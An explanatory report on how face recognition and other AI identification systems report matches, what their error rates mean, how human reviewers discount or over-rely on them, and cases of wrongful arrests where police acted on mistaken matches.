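# How people who review AI identifications respond to known error rates

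## What does an AI identification system tell its operator, and what is its error rate?

AI identification systems compare a sample from an unknown source, such as a photo of a face, with samples from known sources and report which ones resemble it. Police use face recognition, the best-known kind, to identify people in security camera footage, and border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports. Navies use related software to find mines in sonar images. In most of these settings, a human reviewer, such as a police officer, border guard, sailor or forensic examiner, decides whether to accept the identification before anyone acts on it.

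AI identification systems make mistakes, and most reviewers have heard this, but they may not rely on the output less or catch more of the mistakes as a result. Finding out whether they do requires being exact about the software, because "error rate" can mean several different numbers and reviewers can learn about errors in several different ways.

### From photo to match

Face recognition software is used in two ways. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, it checks one face against one claimed identity. At a passport gate, for example, it compares the traveller's live face with the passport photo. In a search, or one-to-many comparison, nobody has claimed an identity, and the software compares one face with every face in a database.

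Both jobs begin with the same steps, which Grother (2026) describes in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests of this software. The software finds the face in the photo and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photos of one person and dissimilar for photos of two people. The system compares two templates to produce a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets that threshold as a matter of policy, depending on which kind of mistake they would rather avoid.

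Similarity scores use a different scale in each product, and they are not the probability that two photos show the same person. Grother ran two photos of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. One from 2024 gave 6,803.72 and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. An algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which was a failed match even though the number is larger than 0.4118.

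Owners can set a threshold so that a search returns only the faces that score above it, if there are any. If they set no threshold, the software returns a candidate list of fixed length, with the most similar faces first, however low their scores. Police often use such lists in investigations. The National Physical Laboratory assumed lists of up to 200 candidates when it tested the software behind Britain's Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). If the person sought has one photo on file, at least 199 of the faces in a list of 200 are wrong. If the person is not on file, all 200 are wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that case at 100%.

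According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), British forces run about 25,000 facial recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody photos. A trained operator looks through the returned faces and passes any match they confirm to an investigating officer, who reviews it again alongside the other evidence. Live recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, leaves less time for review. An alert goes to police near the camera, who decide on the spot what to do. In either case, the error rate that matters to the person identified is that of the software and the reviewers together.

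### Four numbers that go by the name of accuracy

A system can report a match correctly (a true positive, TP) or wrongly (a false positive, FP), and it can report no match correctly (a true negative, TN) or wrongly (a false negative, FN). Four rates are calculated from the counts of these outcomes.

- The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of different-person comparisons that the system wrongly calls a match.
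- The false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), is the share of same-person comparisons that it misses.
- Overall accuracy, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), is the share of all comparisons that it gets right.
- Positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of reported matches that are correct.

Testers usually count a search system's errors per search rather than per comparison, which makes a large difference. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) quotes a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition, against 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. The face recognition figure comes from NIST's one-to-one tests and is equivalent to one error in a million comparisons. A search of 12 million photos makes 12 million comparisons, so at the same threshold it would return about a dozen wrong people on average.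 Systems that search large databases therefore need much stricter thresholds, which lead to more misses.

The National Physical Laboratory measured this trade-off on the Police National Database's algorithm, made by Cognitec. Its testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 99.91% of searches for people in the database. At a threshold of 0.9, that fell to 91.9%, but no search for an absent person produced a false positive. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects (9.9% for Black women).

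A single accuracy figure for all 7,427 searches is not very informative. At the 0.9 threshold, the software got about 96% of the searches right, and every error was a miss. With no threshold, it found 99.91% of the people who were present but got only about 47% of all searches right, because every search for an absent person returned somebody. Both totals would change if the test included a different proportion of absent people, even if the software stayed the same.

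Police forces can also influence the choice of setting. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and were allowed to use a less accurate one.

When people ask how accurate a match is, most have in mind the positive predictive value, which is the share of matches that are correct. It depends on how often the person sought is there to be found. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that live recognition in London in 2024–25 produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, a positive predictive value of 99.5%. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts and 0.0003% of faces scanned, and the second figure is the false positive rate. Positive predictive value is not always this high. *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's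 Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) cites an independent review of the same force's earlier trials, in which the reviewers could confirm only eight of 42 matches.

### Test photos and surveillance stills

The best current software makes almost no errors on good photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers the software that Britain has bought to replace Cognitec's. Within a range of thresholds, the software found the right person in every search and never returned a wrong one. In August 2026 its maker, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it had ranked first in NIST's search of 12 million mugshots and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since 2025. The announcement gives no absolute error rates. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million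 others and had ten algorithms search for it using other photos of him. They ranked the portrait first, with high scores, even when the search photo showed his head turned 90 degrees, but with other photos they gave it weak scores or failed to place it in the top 50.

According to Grother, face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the image lies within the "capture envelope". This is his term for the range of pose, lighting, sharpness and similar factors within which the software works.

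Surveillance stills often fall outside that range, unlike the British test photos, which had about 200 pixels between the eyes. The subjects of those photos were actors, extras and police cadets who knew they were posing, and the photographer retook blurred smartphone shots. The laboratory cautions that scores shift with image quality, so the threshold may need resetting. A threshold that is perfect for portraits may therefore not work on a frame from a shop camera. NIST similarly found in 2018 that the best algorithms failed on fewer than 0.2% of searches with good portraits, but that for at least 10% of images, correct matches could not be distinguished from false positives and a human had to adjudicate.

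Cuellar and colleagues studied how errors change as image quality falls. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, drew a database of 167 from them, and searched it with 167 probe images, of which 83 had a counterpart in the database and 84 did not. They then degraded the probes step by step in contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution, and repeated the experiment 256 times with a well-regarded open-source algorithm and a fixed threshold. Misses rose as quality fell, most steeply with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly peaked near the original quality and then declined, probably because degradation lowers everyone's scores, including those of lookalikes. However, low contrast and excessive brightness could produce many false positives. The highest false positive rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate. Error rates were generally higher for women and Black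 people.

Cuellar and colleagues worry that false positives are most likely when the picture looks ideal, which is also when an investigator is least inclined to question the result. The point about investigators is conjecture, since they did not test any. Their finding about the software also seems to conflict with Grother's slides, which show the opposite for very poor images. In those slides, two different people can get a high match score when one photo is only 32 by 24 pixels, and false matches rise as the head turns away from the camera. The difference may come from the algorithms and the kinds of image damage involved. A database of 167 synthetic faces also offers far fewer chances of a close lookalike than one of 19 million real faces. It seems safe to conclude that poor images cause more misses and that their effect on false positives depends on the software, so a reviewer cannot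 judge that effect by looking at the picture.

When a police search has no threshold, a miss looks like any other result. If blur pushes the right face off the list, the system still returns a full list of other people.

Accuracy in practice may differ from test scores for two more reasons. Some systems search hundreds of millions of faces, many more than the 12 million in NIST's largest test, and Canmetin and colleagues expect accuracy to fall at that scale. Agencies may also run old software. The British laboratory tested version 5.5 of Cognitec's product because the police database used it, but the current version at the time was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

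### How reviewers learn that a system errs

Some reviewers get a stated rate. For the police database, the Home Office published a true positive rate of over 99%, meaning that the algorithm returns a match in over 99% of searches when the right person is on file. The summary gives no false positive rate, and an officer would be mistaken to read "over 99%" as the chance that a given match is right.

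Police more often get a general warning. Under British guidance, search results are "not evidential" and officers must look for corroboration before acting; the usual American phrase is "investigative lead only". Such a warning contains no error rate, so its wording would be the same whether the system is wrong once in ten times or once in ten thousand.

A similarity score beside each candidate varies from result to result, so in principle it can help a reviewer see which matches to doubt more. The reviewer still needs to know what scores that product typically gives when it compares two different people. Even then the score can mislead, because twins and siblings score high against each other.

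Operators can also learn about the error rate by seeing the system's mistakes. An officer who stops someone after a live alert can often check the person's identity within minutes. In a search of old footage, feedback comes late or never, because a wrongly rejected candidate drops out of the case and a wrongly accepted one may be discovered only after an arrest. False alerts are also rare, at ten in 2,077, so many officers will never see one, whatever their training told them about errors.

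### Trust, reliance and what a warning can change

Researchers distinguish trust in a system from reliance on it. Trust is an attitude, which they usually measure by questionnaire, and reliance is how far a reviewer's decisions follow the system's output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that the two can differ, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or think well of it without ever checking its advice. They reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice from an AI system and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is called under-reliance. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the results are a weak guide to how trained examiners behave.

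Discounting means giving a match less weight because the system is known to err. Reviewers can discount a match by having less confidence in it or by overruling the system more often, and they may do the first without the second. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any.

Overruling the system more often is no gain in itself, because a reviewer can do it by rejecting matches at random. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, supplies two measures that keep the possibilities apart. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a reviewer tells correct matches from wrong ones. The criterion, c, is how reluctant the reviewer is to say "match". If H is the share of correct matches that the reviewer accepts and F the share of wrong ones, then

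d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve: 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

Suppose an officer reviews 200 matches, 100 correct and 100 wrong, and then hears that the system often makes mistakes. The table shows the officer's starting point and two possible responses.

| | Correct matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | d′ | c |
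|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 84 | 50 | 1 | −0.5 |
| After it, if only more reluctant | 50 | 16 | 1 | +0.5 |
| After it, if better at telling them apart | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |

Both responses cut the number of wrong matches accepted from 50 to 16. But the officer who has only become more reluctant to accept matches also rejects 34 more correct ones, and so still makes 66 errors in total, as many as before the warning. The officer who has become better at telling correct matches from wrong ones makes only 32 errors. In an experiment that counts only accepted wrong matches, the two responses would look equally good.

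## How much should a known error rate lower confidence in a match?

Judging whether a reviewer discounts matches too little or too much requires knowing how likely those matches are to be right. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, gives that likelihood from how often the system errs and how often the person sought was there to be found.

### From error rates to the chance that a match is right

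Suppose that police run 1,000 searches and that the person they want is in the database in 500 of them. The software ranks that person first in 95% of those 500 searches, or 475. If it always returns a top candidate, 475 of its 1,000 top candidates are right, which is a positive predictive value of 47.5%.

Now suppose the software returns nobody when it misses a culprit who is present, and returns a wrong person in only 5% of the searches where the culprit is absent. It then returns 25 wrong candidates and 475 right ones, so a returned candidate is right 95% of the time.

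For software that can return nobody, let π be the share of searches in which the person sought is in the database, h the share of those searches in which the software returns that person, and f the share of the other searches in which it returns somebody. Then

positive predictive value = πh / [πh + (1 − π)f].

In the example, the hit rate and the positive predictive value are both 95% only because the culprit is present in half of the searches. If the culprit is present in one search in ten, the same software returns 95 right people and 45 wrong ones per 1,000 searches, and the positive predictive value falls to 68%.

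The rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a match is if the person is the right one than if not. With a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, it is 95/5 = 19. A match then turns even odds that the person is the right one into 19 to 1, or 95%, and odds of 1 to 9 into about 2 to 1, or 68%. Reading a 5% false positive rate as a 95% chance of guilt ignores the starting odds and is a version of the "prosecutor's fallacy". *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out that even a tiny false positive rate does not guarantee a high positive predictive value (the share of matches that are correct), because the people sought may make up an even smaller share of those checked.

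The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for real values of h and f, which come from the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police software.

| Threshold | Right person returned, if present | Somebody returned, if absent | Top candidate right, if half are present | Top candidate right, if one in ten is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
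| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 88% | 46% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 97% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 98% |

The hit rate barely changes from row to row, but the confidence a candidate warrants ranges from 10% to nearly 100%. That confidence also depends on who is in the search photo. At a threshold of 0.80, with one in ten of the people searched for present in the database, a candidate is right more than 99% of the time for a photo of a white person but only about 53% of the time for a photo of a Black woman. A single stated accuracy would make reviewers too trusting in some cases and too doubtful in others.

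### Why the size of the database matters

Statisticians argued for years over whether a DNA match from a database search is weaker evidence than a match with someone the police already suspected. Stockmarr held that it is, because comparing many people creates more chances of a coincidental match. Balding replied that the likelihood ratio is the same however the police found the person. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* reconciles the two positions using nq, the expected number of false matches, which is the number of people in the database multiplied by the false positive rate per comparison.

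If the person sought is certainly in the database and the search finds them, each match has about a 1/(1 + nq) chance of being correct, where nq is the expected number of false matches. With 12 million people and a DNA profile that one person in a billion shares, nq is 0.012 and the chance is about 99%. In the earlier face search of the same size, nq is 12 and the chance is about 8%, unless the scores or other evidence distinguish between the 13 candidates.

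Even when the error rate is small, the chance of a false match grows quickly with repeated comparisons. If each comparison has a chance e of a false match, the chance of at least one in n independent comparisons is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* applies this to examiners who match cut wires to tools. At an error rate of 0.7%, an examiner can make only 14 comparisons before the chance of a false match passes 10%. To keep that chance under 10% in a search of 1,000 entries, the error rate has to be about 1 in 10,000 or lower.

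A match can also be weaker evidence when the database is bigger, even if the search returns only one person. *Forensic identification* (2012) models a database that is more likely to include people who are more likely to be guilty. Enlarging it adds people who are less likely to be guilty, so unique matches become more common but more doubtful. In one example, a search produced a unique match about half the time, and one in six of those matches was with the wrong person.

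### Mistakes that have nothing to do with resemblance

In 1993 an Oklahoma jury convicted Timothy Durham of rape, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The evidence included a DNA match that the laboratory had reported after misreading a mixed sample. Later tests excluded him. The rarity of a DNA profile does not make this kind of mistake less likely.

A laboratory can report a match between two people's samples because they happen to share a profile, which has a probability called the random match probability (RMP). If they do not share one, it can still report a match by swapping samples or misreading a result, with a false positive probability (FPP). If the laboratory always reports a match when the suspect really is the source, then

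likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP(1 − RMP)].

If a profile occurs in one in a billion people and the laboratory never errs, the likelihood ratio is a billion. If the laboratory errs once in 1,000 tests, the ratio drops to about 1,000. It would stay there even if the profile occurred in one in a trillion people, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the laboratory.

The effect of a laboratory's error rate depends on the other evidence. If a database search found a suspect and nothing else implicates them, the prior odds that they are the source might be 1 to 10,000. A match would raise those odds to 100,000 to 1 if the laboratory never erred, but only to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%, if its error rate were 1 in 1,000. If other evidence already makes a suspect as likely as not to be the source, a match with the same error rate raises the probability to 99.9%. A juror who reasoned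 this way would be right to acquit the first suspect because of the error rate and to almost ignore it for the second.

Face searches have errors like these too. The National Physical Laboratory's testers had to check 28 images by hand because the results looked odd. In some of them, the software had recognised a small face in the background instead of the subject's, a mistake it could still make even if it were better at telling lookalikes apart.

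### Lower confidence without more overruling

A reviewer can take an error rate fully into account and still accept every match. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed participants pairs of faces and a simulated system's verdict on each, "same" or "different". They told them, truthfully, that the system would be right 92.3% of the time (72 of 78 pairs).

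Consider a participant who has no idea which six verdicts are wrong. Accepting everything gives 72 right answers. Suppose the participant instead decides that a system with a 7.7% error rate deserves overruling 7.7% of the time, and picks six verdicts at random. On average about 5.5 of those six were correct, so the participant spoils 5.5 right answers to repair half a wrong one, and accuracy falls to about 85.8%:

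0.923 × 0.923 + 0.077 × 0.077 ≈ 0.858.

As long as the system is right more than half the time, overruling its verdicts at random lowers accuracy on average. The best this participant can do is be 92.3% sure of each verdict and overrule none. An experimenter who counted only overrulings would wrongly conclude that the stated accuracy had no effect.

Hearing that a system has a 7.7% error rate should lower the confidence of someone who thought it infallible and raise the confidence of someone who expected it to be right 80% of the time. According to Hua and colleagues, people err on about 20% to 30% of unfamiliar faces in standard tests, so many of them would have good reason to rely more on the system after hearing this rate.

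Under Raees and Papangelis's definition, whether a reviewer over-relied on the system depends on the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that a definition has to allow for the limited information the person had when deciding. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) provides a measure that does this. It defines appropriate reliance as how often a rational decision-maker who sees both the human's recommendation and the system's would choose the system's when the two differ.

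A system that is right 92.3% of the time gets 923 of 1,000 pairs right and 77 wrong. If a person who is right 75% of the time makes errors independently of the system, they will disagree with it on about 231 of the pairs it got right and 58 of the pairs it got wrong. The system is therefore right in 80% of disagreements, so someone who knew only the two verdicts should side with it every time. This would be rational even though the person would miss all 77 errors.

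### When a second look adds information

A reviewer can improve on the system only by knowing something more about the particular match. A verdict that is 92.3% likely to be right has odds of 12 to 1 of being right. If wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally bad, the reviewer should overrule it only on evidence that is at least 12 times as likely to appear if the verdict is wrong as if it is right. A scar on one face and not the other might be that strong, but a vague feeling that the eyes look different probably isn't.

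The results in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) can be used to estimate how much evidence an ordinary second look provides. The researchers showed 801 untrained people good-quality photos of different people whom four commercial algorithms would wrongly match at various thresholds, mixed with some true pairs, and told them nothing about the algorithms' verdicts. The reviewers correctly judged 67% of the true pairs to be the same person. They wrongly judged 8.5% of the false pairs that would pass only the loosest thresholds to be the same person, and 21% of those that would pass the strictest.

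Reviewers therefore gave an answer other than "same" for 33% of true pairs and for between 79% and 91.5% of false ones. Such an answer was only 2.4 to 2.8 times as likely for a false pair as for a true one, far short of 12. On these figures, an average reviewer's doubt should overturn a match only if the match initially had less than about a 70% to 73% chance of being right. This threshold is rough because the true pairs were the hardest available, "not sure" counted as "different", and nine of every twelve pairs were false, which may have made people readier to say "different". A reviewer who is absolutely certain also deserves more weight than one who is wavering.

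Edakoth and colleagues warn that strict thresholds make human oversight harder, because the errors that remain are close lookalikes. Each error that reaches a reviewer is harder to catch, but that doesn't justify loose thresholds. The strictest band in the study lets through about a hundredth as many false pairs as the loosest, and reviewers accept those pairs at two and a half times the rate. If the test pairs are typical of their bands, about one-fortieth as many wrong matches get past both the algorithm and the reviewer in the strictest band as in the loosest.

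A reviewer's general accuracy overstates the value of their check if they tend to make the same errors as the algorithm. Two tests that each have a 1 in 100 chance of a false match will both give one 1 time in 10,000 if their errors are independent. If they always err on the same pairs, the rate is still 1 in 100. Real reviewers are somewhere in between. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) note in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* that human accuracy on a pair of faces correlates with an algorithm's similarity score, so people and algorithms are likely to err on the same pairs.

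Shared errors also make disagreement less informative. In the example of 1,000 pairs, suppose the person is still right 75% of the time overall but correctly judges only 27 of the 77 pairs that the system gets wrong, instead of 58. The system is then right in 88% of disagreements, up from 80%.

A check can be independent of the algorithm's match if it uses different features or evidence. Reviewers can look at scars, marks and tattoos, which an algorithm may ignore. An alibi or a phone record doesn't depend on the suspect's face. A witness's identification of the suspect from a photo adds less support than it seems to, because the witness is judging resemblance, which is also how the search chose the suspect.

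Independence also depends on whether people see the algorithm's answer before making their own judgment. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that earlier studies found large gains when people and algorithms judged the same faces separately and their answers were then combined. The few studies in which people could see the algorithm's answer while they worked did not find such gains. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) found that these teams performed most like the least efficient statistical models of joint decision-making.

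### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far both kinds of mistake have counted equally. They seldom do, since jailing an innocent person is usually worse than losing a lead. Let p be the probability that the match is right, W the cost of acting on a wrong match and M the cost of failing to act on a right one. Acting is better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which means when

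p > W / (W + M).

If W and M are equal, the bar is 50%. The jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer makes W ten times M, which raises the bar to 91%. *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, a paper on police line-ups, uses 0.51 to illustrate probable cause and 0.95 to illustrate proof beyond reasonable doubt. The 0.95 figure implies that a wrong conviction is 19 times as bad as a wrong acquittal. The candidate from the first example, at 47.5%, is below both of the paper's figures.

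Overruling matches at random is not justified even when one kind of error is worse than the other. A reviewer who cannot tell good matches from bad should act on all of them if their positive predictive value meets the required threshold, and otherwise on none. A value of 92.3% meets Blackstone's threshold but not the 95% one.

However, reluctance to accept matches can help a reviewer who has some ability to tell correct matches from wrong ones. The officer in the earlier example became more reluctant after a warning but no better at telling them apart, and made 66 errors both before and after it. If rejecting a correct match counts as 1 and accepting a wrong one counts as 10, the weighted total of those errors falls from 516 to 210. Becoming better at telling them apart, instead of more reluctant, would bring it down to 176.

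When missing a real match would be much worse than a false alarm, a reviewer should act even on an unlikely match. If sailing over a mine is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary detour, a captain should turn away from anything with more than a 1% chance of being a mine.

A match too weak to justify an arrest can still justify a less drastic step, such as checking where someone was that day. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2025) cites a police chief who estimated that his force's system misidentified suspects in 96% of cases. If so, the odds that a given match was right were 1 to 24, and investigators would have needed independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 456 to raise the probability that it was right to 95%.

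## How have police treated face recognition matches they were told could be wrong?

Police forces usually warn officers that a face recognition match may be wrong, but don't say how often. Officers who were given these warnings have still arrested innocent people, sometimes when they already had evidence that contradicted the match. The known arrests show how this happens but not how often, because hardly anyone counts the matches that officers reject.

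### Warnings without error rates

In 2017 the US Justice Department published the *Face Recognition Policy Development Template*, a model policy for state and local police. An optional rule in the template requires outside investigators to accept a statement before requesting a search. The statement describes the result as "only" an "investigative lead" and, in capitals, "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION". It also says that any connection between the person and the crime must come from further investigation.

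Detroit's police adopted almost the same statement in September 2019, according to Wessler (2024) in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. Wessler works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaign group that opposes police use of the technology and represents some of the people arrested. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center (2022), a state intelligence office, must attach the statement to every identification it sends out. Agencies that search the FBI's mugshots may not arrest anyone on a search result alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

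Such warnings tell officers to look for more evidence, but not how strong it has to be. An officer could comply by checking phone records, or just by showing a witness a photo.

### From match to arrest

Christopher Gatlin's case is unusually well documented because a court examined it and police filmed a key step. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how two men beat a security guard on a train platform near St. Louis. Under the city's policy, face recognition results were "nonscientific" and could not be the sole basis for any decision. Detective Matthew Shute ran a face recognition search on a blurred still in which a hood and a surgical mask hid part of one attacker's face. The software returned several possible matches, and Shute pursued Gatlin, who had no apparent ties to the scene.

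The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He looked at six photos, discarded Gatlin's and pointed to another man. A second detective then urged him to picture the two men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. Prosecutors dropped the charges after a judge threw out the identification.

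A defence lawyer asked Shute in court whether he thought this was a reliable way to identify a suspect. He answered, "I do not." His answer shows that an officer can agree with the warning in principle despite having acted against it. It doesn't show what he believed when he made the case, because he testified more than two years after the arrest.

In Robert Williams's case in Detroit, someone had stolen watches from an expensive store in 2018, and Michigan's software returned hundreds of possible matches for the thief's face. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state, picked Williams. She later testified that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. A witness then chose him from a photo lineup, and Wessler reports that police obtained the arrest warrant based only on the match and the lineup. They arrested Williams in January 2020 and held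 him for about 30 hours.

Michigan's state police told the Post that they rely on investigators to corroborate every lead, but the investigators had received a name that an expert had already approved. The theft dated from 2018, so the investigators may have done much of their work before Detroit adopted its warning. But the timing can't explain Porcha Woodruff's arrest for a carjacking in February 2023, more than three years after the policy took effect. Detroit police again followed a wrong match with a photo lineup and an arrest, although Woodruff was eight months pregnant.

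In Robert Dillon's case in Florida, police relied on a face recognition match despite considerable contrary evidence, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit. The complaint is one side's account, though it quotes the investigator's notes and the warrant.

Since April 2022, police in Jacksonville Beach had been under a written order to treat face recognition results as "strictly investigative leads". In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's there. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage on a computer screen, and the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to other agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran a face recognition search and emailed O'Connell the result. O'Connell recorded it in his notes as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away.

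O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. According to the complaint, Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose, and O'Connell replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, but a search of licence plate readers found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the crime. The manager, however, picked Dillon from six photos and wrote that she was 100% sure.

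The complaint alleges that O'Connell's warrant application left out the phone call, the plate search, the words "regular customer" and the distance to Dillon's home. A judge signed the warrant, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024. Dillon spent the night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in October. Nobody disputes the arrest or the dropped charges, but O'Connell's reasons for the alleged omissions are still for the court to determine.

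Investigators in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted to identify a woman who had used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars. Their face recognition software suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, and US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million* (2026) reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been more than 1,200 miles from the crime. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

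Lipps's lawsuit makes several further allegations:

- The detective knew that she lived in Tennessee and did not match the physical description of the woman on camera.
- He did not disclose that the search had used the photo on the fake ID instead of the surveillance footage. If so, the software had compared Lipps with whoever was pictured on the card.
- Fargo's police had no policy or training on face recognition, so he may have had no formal warning.
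- Police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the result insufficient on its own to support charges.

If the last allegation is true, one force discounted the result and another charged her.

In England, Thames Valley Police had Alvi Choudhury arrested for a burglary in Milton Keynes after a face recognition search matched him to a camera still, although the national guidance was that matches are "investigative leads only". He lived about 100 miles away in Southampton and had no convictions. His photo, taken more than four years before the burglary, was on file only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. After he had spent almost ten hours in custody, officers came to interview him and quickly agreed that he was not the man in the picture. His solicitor, Gould, gives this account in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested Because of Police Facial*.

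Unlike in the other cases, the software used in Choudhury's case had published error rates. Gould cites Home Office false positive rates of 5.3% for Asian men, such as Choudhury, and 0% for white men. It is unclear whether the officers knew these rates. They could have corrected their mistake without them, since their colleagues did so by looking at Choudhury.

Officers in these cases could easily have discovered the errors. Distance alone was a reason to doubt the match to Dillon, Lipps or Choudhury. Yu and Wessler, also writing for the ACLU, report that Michael Oliver in Detroit had full tattoo sleeves that the suspect lacked, and that Trevis Williams in New York was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man police wanted.

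A warning can also be lost as a match passes from one person to the next. Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list, and someone on the list ran a face recognition search and replied with her name. Yu and Wessler report that the bank told police in the first county about the software, but told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Detectives in those two counties had no obvious reason to look up a face recognition error rate. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant's email also contained no caveat, although his office's policies did.

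### How a similarity score became a probability

The 93% was a similarity score, though "a 93% match" sounds like a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. On some products' scales, two strangers who look alike might easily score 93%.

O'Connell could have learned from the rest of the candidate list whether Dillon stood out. He would have if the next person scored 60%, but not if ten other similar-looking men scored 92%. According to the complaint, the sergeant didn't say how many candidates there were or give their scores, and nothing indicates that O'Connell asked.

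The phrase then went into the warrant application, so the judge read it too. Other officers have expressed even more certainty. The Post found a police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another that said police had used software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

Misreading the score does not fully explain Dillon's arrest. Suppose O'Connell thought the score meant a 93% probability that the match was right, or odds of about 13 to 1. He also knew that the culprit was a regular customer and that Dillon lived 300 miles away. If half of the people a search might wrongly return live that far from the restaurant, but only one in 100 of its regulars do, the distance is 50 times as likely if the match is wrong. That lowers the odds to about 1 to 4, a probability of roughly 21%. Even someone who believed the number should have doubted the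 match, unless the manager's choice of photo was strong enough evidence to outweigh the distance.

### Did officers break the rules, or were the rules too weak?

The agencies that run face recognition systems mostly blame the officers who use them. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs Florida's statewide system, responded to Dillon's lawsuit by saying that results "are never 'matches'". According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026), the office said that its training makes this clear and that liability rests solely with any officer who arrests someone on a result alone. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office called the arrest "a people problem" and pointed to an agreement that Jacksonville Beach officers would take its training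 before using the system.

The ACLU at first sued the Pinellas sheriff as well, saying that his system had misidentified Dillon. In its amended complaint, the ACLU dropped him and did not name the program that produced the 93%. Sheriff T.K. Waters of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, is still a defendant. He has also said that a face recognition hit is not probable cause, and that he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer brought him one.

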